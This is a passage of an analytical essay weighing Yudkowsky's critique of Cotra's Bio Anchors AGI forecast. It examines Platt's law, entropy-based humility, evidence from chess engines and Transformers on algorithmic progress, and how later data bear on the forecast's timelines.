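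The same reasoning applies to evolution. Carl Shulman argued in a comment on the essay that evolution's total computation rules out very distant forecasts, such as Robin Hanson's, but little else. In the review *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, the evolution anchor alone doesn't reach a 50% chance of AGI until about 2090.

Karnofsky's reading also leaves part of Yudkowsky's complaint unanswered. Cotra recognised that a limit of this kind should make her dates too late, but she thought obstacles such as regulation could make them too early, and she treated the result as a central estimate. That step depends on two unknown errors roughly cancelling. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, said he keeps Cotra's framework but replaces her anchors with his own range of compute requirements. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, replied that finding that range is the hard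 part, as Yudkowsky had said.

### Always thirty years away

Yudkowsky was also suspicious of the date. Platt's law, an observation by the writer Charles Platt, is that people always predict AI thirty years ahead, and Cotra, writing in 2020, had chosen 2050. The science fiction author Vernor Vinge cited the law in a 1993 speech in which he predicted superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", so Yudkowsky suspects that the figure was partly a joke about it. He thinks Vinge's more serious estimate was another remark in the speech, that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Yudkowsky suggests that thirty years sounds reasonable to people, and that a model with enough uncertain inputs lets its author reach that figure unintentionally.

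Matthew Barnett, who works on AI forecasting, checked Platt's law by drawing it on a chart of past predictions. At first he thought it held up well for a half-serious rule. Karnofsky doubted that a fitted line would match it, and when Barnett ran a regression, he agreed that the result didn't look good for the law. The trend implied that a forecast made in 2020 would look more than thirty years ahead. The fit improved when Barnett left out every prediction later than 2100, a choice he called arbitrary, and the median forecast was then 25 years ahead.

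People have often predicted AGI in "a few decades", but the exact figure of thirty years is partly an accident of Cotra's rounding. Her forecast also seems less sensitive to its inputs than Yudkowsky implied. Alexander changed the weights on the anchors, cut the spending limit and economic growth, and made algorithms improve faster and prices fall more slowly, and the median moved only to about 2065. Some of these changes offset each other, so this is a limited test.

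A habit of predicting that AGI is thirty years away also can't show that a particular forecast is wrong, because someone who predicts this every year will eventually be right. Karnofsky argued from Yudkowsky's own expectations that if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2040, a 1988 prediction that it would arrive between 2010 and 2020 was impressively close for its time.

Yudkowsky's early dates were no better. In 1999, as a teenager, he wrote that the most realistic estimate for a self-improving AI to surpass humanity was 2020, and he once had a T-shirt spray-painted with "Singularity 2005" at a science fiction convention. He included both dates in the essay after Luke Muehlhauser read a draft and said he ought to acknowledge them. He argues, fairly, that his mistakes don't prevent other people from doing better, but they do matter when he says that biological forecasts have never worked. Christiano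 asked what those forecasts had done worse than, and said he found Moravec's view more reasonable than Yudkowsky's view ten years later. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that good forecasters often can't spell out their methods and that their criticisms can still be valuable. Christiano accepted this, but still thought that a claim about a track record needed a comparison, which Yudkowsky doesn't provide.

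### Humbali and the median of 50,000 years

The last argument is about what a person should do when unsure. A character called Humbali says that Yudkowsky expects AGI sooner than Open Philanthropy does, and so packs his probability into fewer years. His distribution has lower entropy, which is a measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

entropy = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the probability that AGI arrives in year *i*. Humbali concludes that if Yudkowsky might be wrong, he should spread his probability more widely and move towards 2050.

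Yudkowsky answers with a much wider forecast. People have existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so someone who knew nothing else might guess that it will take about another 50,000. If we spread the probability evenly over the next 100,000 years, the median is 50,000 years away and the entropy is 16.6 bits, compared with 6.6 bits for an even spread over one century. By Humbali's measure, the wider forecast is extremely humble. But it also implies 99% confidence that nobody will build AGI in the next thousand years, which Humbali has to admit sounds overconfident. He wants people to fall back on 2050 because it already seems natural to him, not because he wants the highest entropy.

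One commenter pointed out that higher entropy doesn't have to mean a later date. Suppose a forecaster puts 10% on the 2030s, 30% on the 2040s and 60% on the 2050s. Giving each decade a third raises the entropy but moves the median from the 2050s to the 2040s. Another commenter added that a person's probabilities should already include the chance of being wrong. Someone who finds a specific mistake should go back to what they believed before making it, which could mean a date earlier or later than 2050.

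This premise holds up better against the replies than the other three, but it does little to undermine Bio Anchors. Yudkowsky says in the essay that Open Philanthropy never argued like Humbali, and Karnofsky agreed that the forecast gives no reason to change your mind if you expect AI sooner on other grounds. However, Karnofsky said that he and Cotra tend to move their dates later because they think a claim this large carries a burden of proof, which is also a preference for later dates without specific evidence. A commenter objected that the burden is reversed when people are deciding how to prepare, since waiting is the more dangerous mistake. Karnofsky agreed and said that he often acts as though there are only 10 to 15 years left.

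## Insight and hardware in the record of deep learning

Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that nobody could graph progress in algorithms. Carl Shulman thought that compute explained more of AI's progress than research labour did, because compute had grown far more. In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argued that experiments can help separate the effects of hardware and software, for instance by running old programs on new machines. Vanessa Kosoy doubted that extra compute could replace new ideas. She asked whether the search methods of classic chess programs could match DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo with any reasonable amount of compute, or whether a 1960s-style chatbot could compete with GPT-3.

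### Chess programs on the wrong machines

Paul Christiano, who had asked for experiments with old and new chess programs, used Fritz, the 1995 world computer chess champion, as his baseline. With modern software, a team could have won that championship using about 50 times less compute than Fritz. If the team had instead used the old software on modern hardware, it could have won while spending well over 1,000 times less on compute. By this measure, hardware mattered several times more, even though investment in software had grown much faster.

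The order reverses if the goal is to play as well as the programs of 2015. Older programs gain so little from extra compute at that level that, Christiano wrote, "you basically just can't scale old algorithms up to modern performance".

Hippke, who ran the experiments, also compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of the chess program Stockfish. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, the old version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the new one, while a good home computer had become only eight times faster. The faster computer closed 30 to 50% of the gap in playing strength, depending on the ratings used. These were all fast games, and longer ones might produce a different result.

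The two comparisons imply very different rates of algorithmic progress in chess, so any estimate of the rate depends on the standard of play chosen. A 50-fold saving over about 20 years means that software halved the compute needed every three and a half years. A 32-fold saving over eight years means a halving about every 19 months.

Shulman pointed out that new algorithms often work badly on old machines. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, answered that modern Stockfish beats historical programs on equal hardware, except on computers so old that they lack the memory to load it. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would play at Garry Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat him. For chess, at least, something like Yudkowsky's textbook from the future now exists, although the people who wrote it had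 much faster machines.

Progress in other fields looked steadier than his argument might suggest. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for Yudkowsky's own institute, Grace (2013) found that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Most of the algorithmic gains were small, and together they produced fairly smooth progress.

### GPT-2 without the Transformer

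Bio Anchors assumed that better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky tested this assumption by applying it to the past. OpenAI's language model GPT-2, released in 2019, used the Transformer, a network design from 2017. If the assumption were right, developers with only pre-Transformer methods should have been able to match GPT-2 with about twice its compute. Developers with only the techniques of 2006 should also have been able to build a program that played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. Yudkowsky thought these implications were plainly wrong.

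Ajeya Cotra replied that her definition gives a good team several years and a very large budget to find the best use of the older methods. She thought such a team could have matched GPT models a couple of years earlier with somewhat more compute, and AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more, but she wasn't sure of the exact ratios. Daniel Kokotajlo suggested as another defence that the halving time is an average and some tasks improve much faster.

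In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues later measured something close to the GPT-2 ratio. They trained small language models (fewer than 30 million parameters). They replaced the components of a modern Transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

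They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach modest accuracy and 29 times as much to reach higher accuracy. If the trend is extended to the amounts of compute developers used in 2017, the LSTM would need about 77 times as much.

Yudkowsky's example implied a ratio of 2, so he was right about GPT-2 even if 77 is several times too high. The figure could be that far off, because it was extrapolated from small models and researchers have spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers. The experiments covered only language, so they don't show whether he was right about Go.

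Even averaged over a longer period, the assumed rate of progress is too low for large training runs. Halving the compute needed every two to three years would have multiplied efficiency by 13 to 45 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of about 3,360-fold for a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the trend among notable models in 2023. But for a run of only 10^16 FLOP, they think the gain could be as small as 20-fold, which is within Cotra's range.

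### An insight that grows with compute

The difference between 20 and 3,360 comes from scale-dependent improvements, which save a larger factor of compute the more compute a developer uses. A language model's prediction error falls as training compute *C* rises, roughly according to

error = floor + *a* × *C*^(−α)

where the floor is the error that no amount of training can remove, and *a* and α depend on the design. If the Transformer has exponent α and the LSTM a smaller exponent β, the Transformer's saving grows in proportion to *C*^(1 − β/α). In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a developer's compute grows 4.1-fold a year and its Transformers' advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year. This means that each tenfold increase in compute slightly more than doubles the advantage.

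They estimate that the switch to Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352 at the 2023 level of compute. The "Chinchilla" correction of 2022, when researchers realised that they should use more of their compute on additional data and less on making networks bigger, contributed another factor of 3.7. Everything else they counted contributed a factor of 2.6.

This supports Yudkowsky on how much a single insight can matter. One design change produced most of the measured gain, and nobody could have predicted it by extending a trend of small improvements. But it also supports Shulman, because the same insight would have helped far less if compute had stopped growing. Small experiments can also fail to show how useful such an idea is, so researchers may need large computers to recognise it. The hardware requirement that Yudkowsky describes as falling has fallen partly because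 more hardware became available.

Scale-dependence also makes progress hard to measure. A developer might make one improvement to its Transformers, worth a constant factor of two, and then train larger models each year without any new ideas. Its algorithms would seem to improve by 63% a year if the baseline were LSTMs, but not at all after the first step if it were ordinary Transformers.

### How fast the requirement has been falling

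Anson Ho, who led a 2024 study that put the gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in 2026. Estimates of the yearly fall in compute needed for a given ability ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Ho's best guess was tenfold, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. He took seriously Parker Whitfill's argument that the 2024 study ignored differences between companies' software and might have overstated the growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

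Ho doubted that new algorithms could explain such a rate. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency had risen tenfold a year, it should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, yet the two designs are fairly similar. He thinks scale-dependence and better training data both explain part of the difference. Developers now filter their data heavily and train weaker models on text written by strong ones.

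*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates even faster progress. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the further training they receive after learning to predict text. For each level of ability, the author drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on an average weighted by the author's judgment. These figures describe how quickly developers catch up with abilities that someone has already achieved, which may be easier than reaching new ones. The author expected a fall of about 20-fold the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

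Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks most such figures are misleading. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, published in February 2026, he guesses that improvements to the learning algorithm itself have saved perhaps a factor of ten since 2018, on top of the Transformer. That is about 30% a year, close to what Cotra assumed. He checked his view against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests but costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. He suggests that this 600-fold saving could consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the software to the hardware and 8 from better data.

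So the answer depends partly on whether better data counts as algorithmic progress. For Yudkowsky's purposes it should, because his argument covers anything people learn that lets them build AGI with less compute. But a small model that learns from a large one also depends on the compute used to train the large one.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, infers that governments would probably fail if they tried to hold back algorithms by law while letting training runs grow. Larger runs make good ideas easier to notice: even a badly built Transformer would now obviously beat an LSTM. A cap on training runs should stay effective for longer than people had thought, because it would also slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it. That makes Yudkowsky's demand that the cap be lowered over time less urgent.

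MIRI's estimate seems to count against this, since it shows the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falling very quickly. Some of that fall probably comes from small models learning from large ones, and under a cap nobody would train larger models to learn from. But Ho points out that some studies try to exclude models trained this way and still find very fast progress. Forethought acknowledges that its best evidence concerns the first stage of training, in which models learn to predict text, and that the evidence for later stages is only suggestive.

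### Bio Anchors with a better estimate

In February 2026, Scott Alexander explained on Astral Codex Ten why Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report had predicted too late a date for transformative AI. He relied on John Crox's comparison of the forecast with data from Epoch AI. Effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from algorithmic progress, had grown 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra had expected 3.6-fold. Physical compute had grown somewhat faster than she expected, but most of the error came from algorithms, whose efficiency had improved by about 200% a year rather than the 30% she estimated. When Crox put the new figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, it predicted AGI in 2030.

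A simple calculation shows why this input matters so much. If effective compute has to grow by 12 orders of magnitude and multiplies by *g* each year, the wait in years is

12 / log₁₀ *g*

The last three rows of the table combine Ho's range for algorithms with the measured growth in physical compute, which also happens to be 3.6-fold.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap |
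|---|---|---|
| Cotra's expectation | 3.6 | 21.6 |
| Epoch AI's data, as Crox used them | 10.7 | 11.7 |
| Low end of Ho's range (2-fold) | 7.2 | 14.0 |
| Ho's best guess (10-fold) | 36 | 7.7 |
| High end of Ho's range (50-fold) | 180 | 5.3 |

Starting from 2020, the gap closes in 2041 at Cotra's growth rate and in 2031 at the measured rate. Her own median was later than 2041 because she expected growth to slow. The calculation treats physical compute and algorithms as separate factors, but if many algorithmic gains depend on scale, a slowdown in chips or spending would reduce growth in both.

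Alexander concludes that the method was sound but one bad input made the result wrong. Cotra had said she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, had halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to two to three years because she expected progress towards transformative AI to be slower than progress on a narrow, well-defined test. Two years later Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed.

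The other reading is that the model failed where Yudkowsky had said it would, in the part that nobody knew how to graph. Cotra's caution was only part of the problem. If she had used the 16-month figure unchanged, effective compute would have grown about 4.7-fold a year and the gap would have taken 18 years to close, still six years too long. The best measurement available in 2020 underestimated the pace of algorithmic progress, and six years later Ho's range is wide enough to move the answer by almost nine years.

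Both readings are partly right. It was possible to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress, and a better estimate would have greatly improved the forecast. But Yudkowsky was right that a careful hardware graph could not make up for a poor estimate of knowledge.

### How Yudkowsky's 2021 predictions have done

Yudkowsky also wrote in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that if developers scaled "the exact GPT architecture" up to Cotra's estimate for a human-sized network, he mostly expected its improvement to level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about what he imagined GPT-4 would be. AI has since gone far beyond GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. As of 16 September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first overall, with a score of 166 on an index that combines many benchmarks. The model led in mathematics but not in software engineering.

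This doesn't directly refute him, because developers have changed the models' design, data and training as well as their size. But the closest evidence counts against him. Gundlach and colleagues found that a Transformer with older components improved with compute at almost the same rate as a modern one, so the newer components don't seem to be what kept progress going. Their models were far too small, however, to rule out a plateau at the size he had in mind.

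He was also wrong to doubt mixture-of-experts, a technique that divides a network into parts and uses only some of them for each piece of text. He said its success was not his main expectation. DeepSeek-V3 uses it, and Gundlach and colleagues credit it with a twofold saving. Forethought cites studies that found 7-fold and 20-fold savings, which grew with compute. His broader prediction that some improvement within deep learning would upset Cotra's calculations was more accurate than his guess about which one.

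Yudkowsky allowed that AGI might still come from gradient descent, but thought that in that case it would probably arrive before about 2040. If it took longer, he expected people to find a more efficient method first. Nothing has contradicted this prediction so far, but it was cautious, since it allowed for success with either gradient descent or a new method.

Whether a paradigm shift has already happened depends mostly on how one counts reasoning training. Since 2024, developers have trained models to work through a problem at length before answering, often by rewarding them for answers that a computer can confirm are correct. Alexander sees a bend in the trend at that point but doesn't think it is the kind of shift Yudkowsky predicted. Forethought thinks this training was probably the greatest single leap in AI performance of the last few years. Byrnes agrees that it is important but doesn't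 think anyone can properly express it as a saving in compute. Others have tried, and Gundlach and colleagues cite one estimate that equates it to about ten times the original training compute, although the models also cost much more to run.

Yudkowsky's own examples support calling reasoning models a paradigm shift more strongly than Alexander allows. He described earlier paradigms by how AI used computing power. Chess programs used it to search through moves, while deep learning uses most of it for training. Reasoning models use much more of it while answering. He also counted improved mixture-of-experts as a "relatively small paradigm shift" within deep learning, and by that standard reasoning training surely qualifies. It is still a much smaller change than the replacement for gradient descent that he guaranteed would come eventually. Byrnes also expects a larger shift, to a kind of AI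 that would need very little compute to reach AGI once people knew how to build it efficiently.
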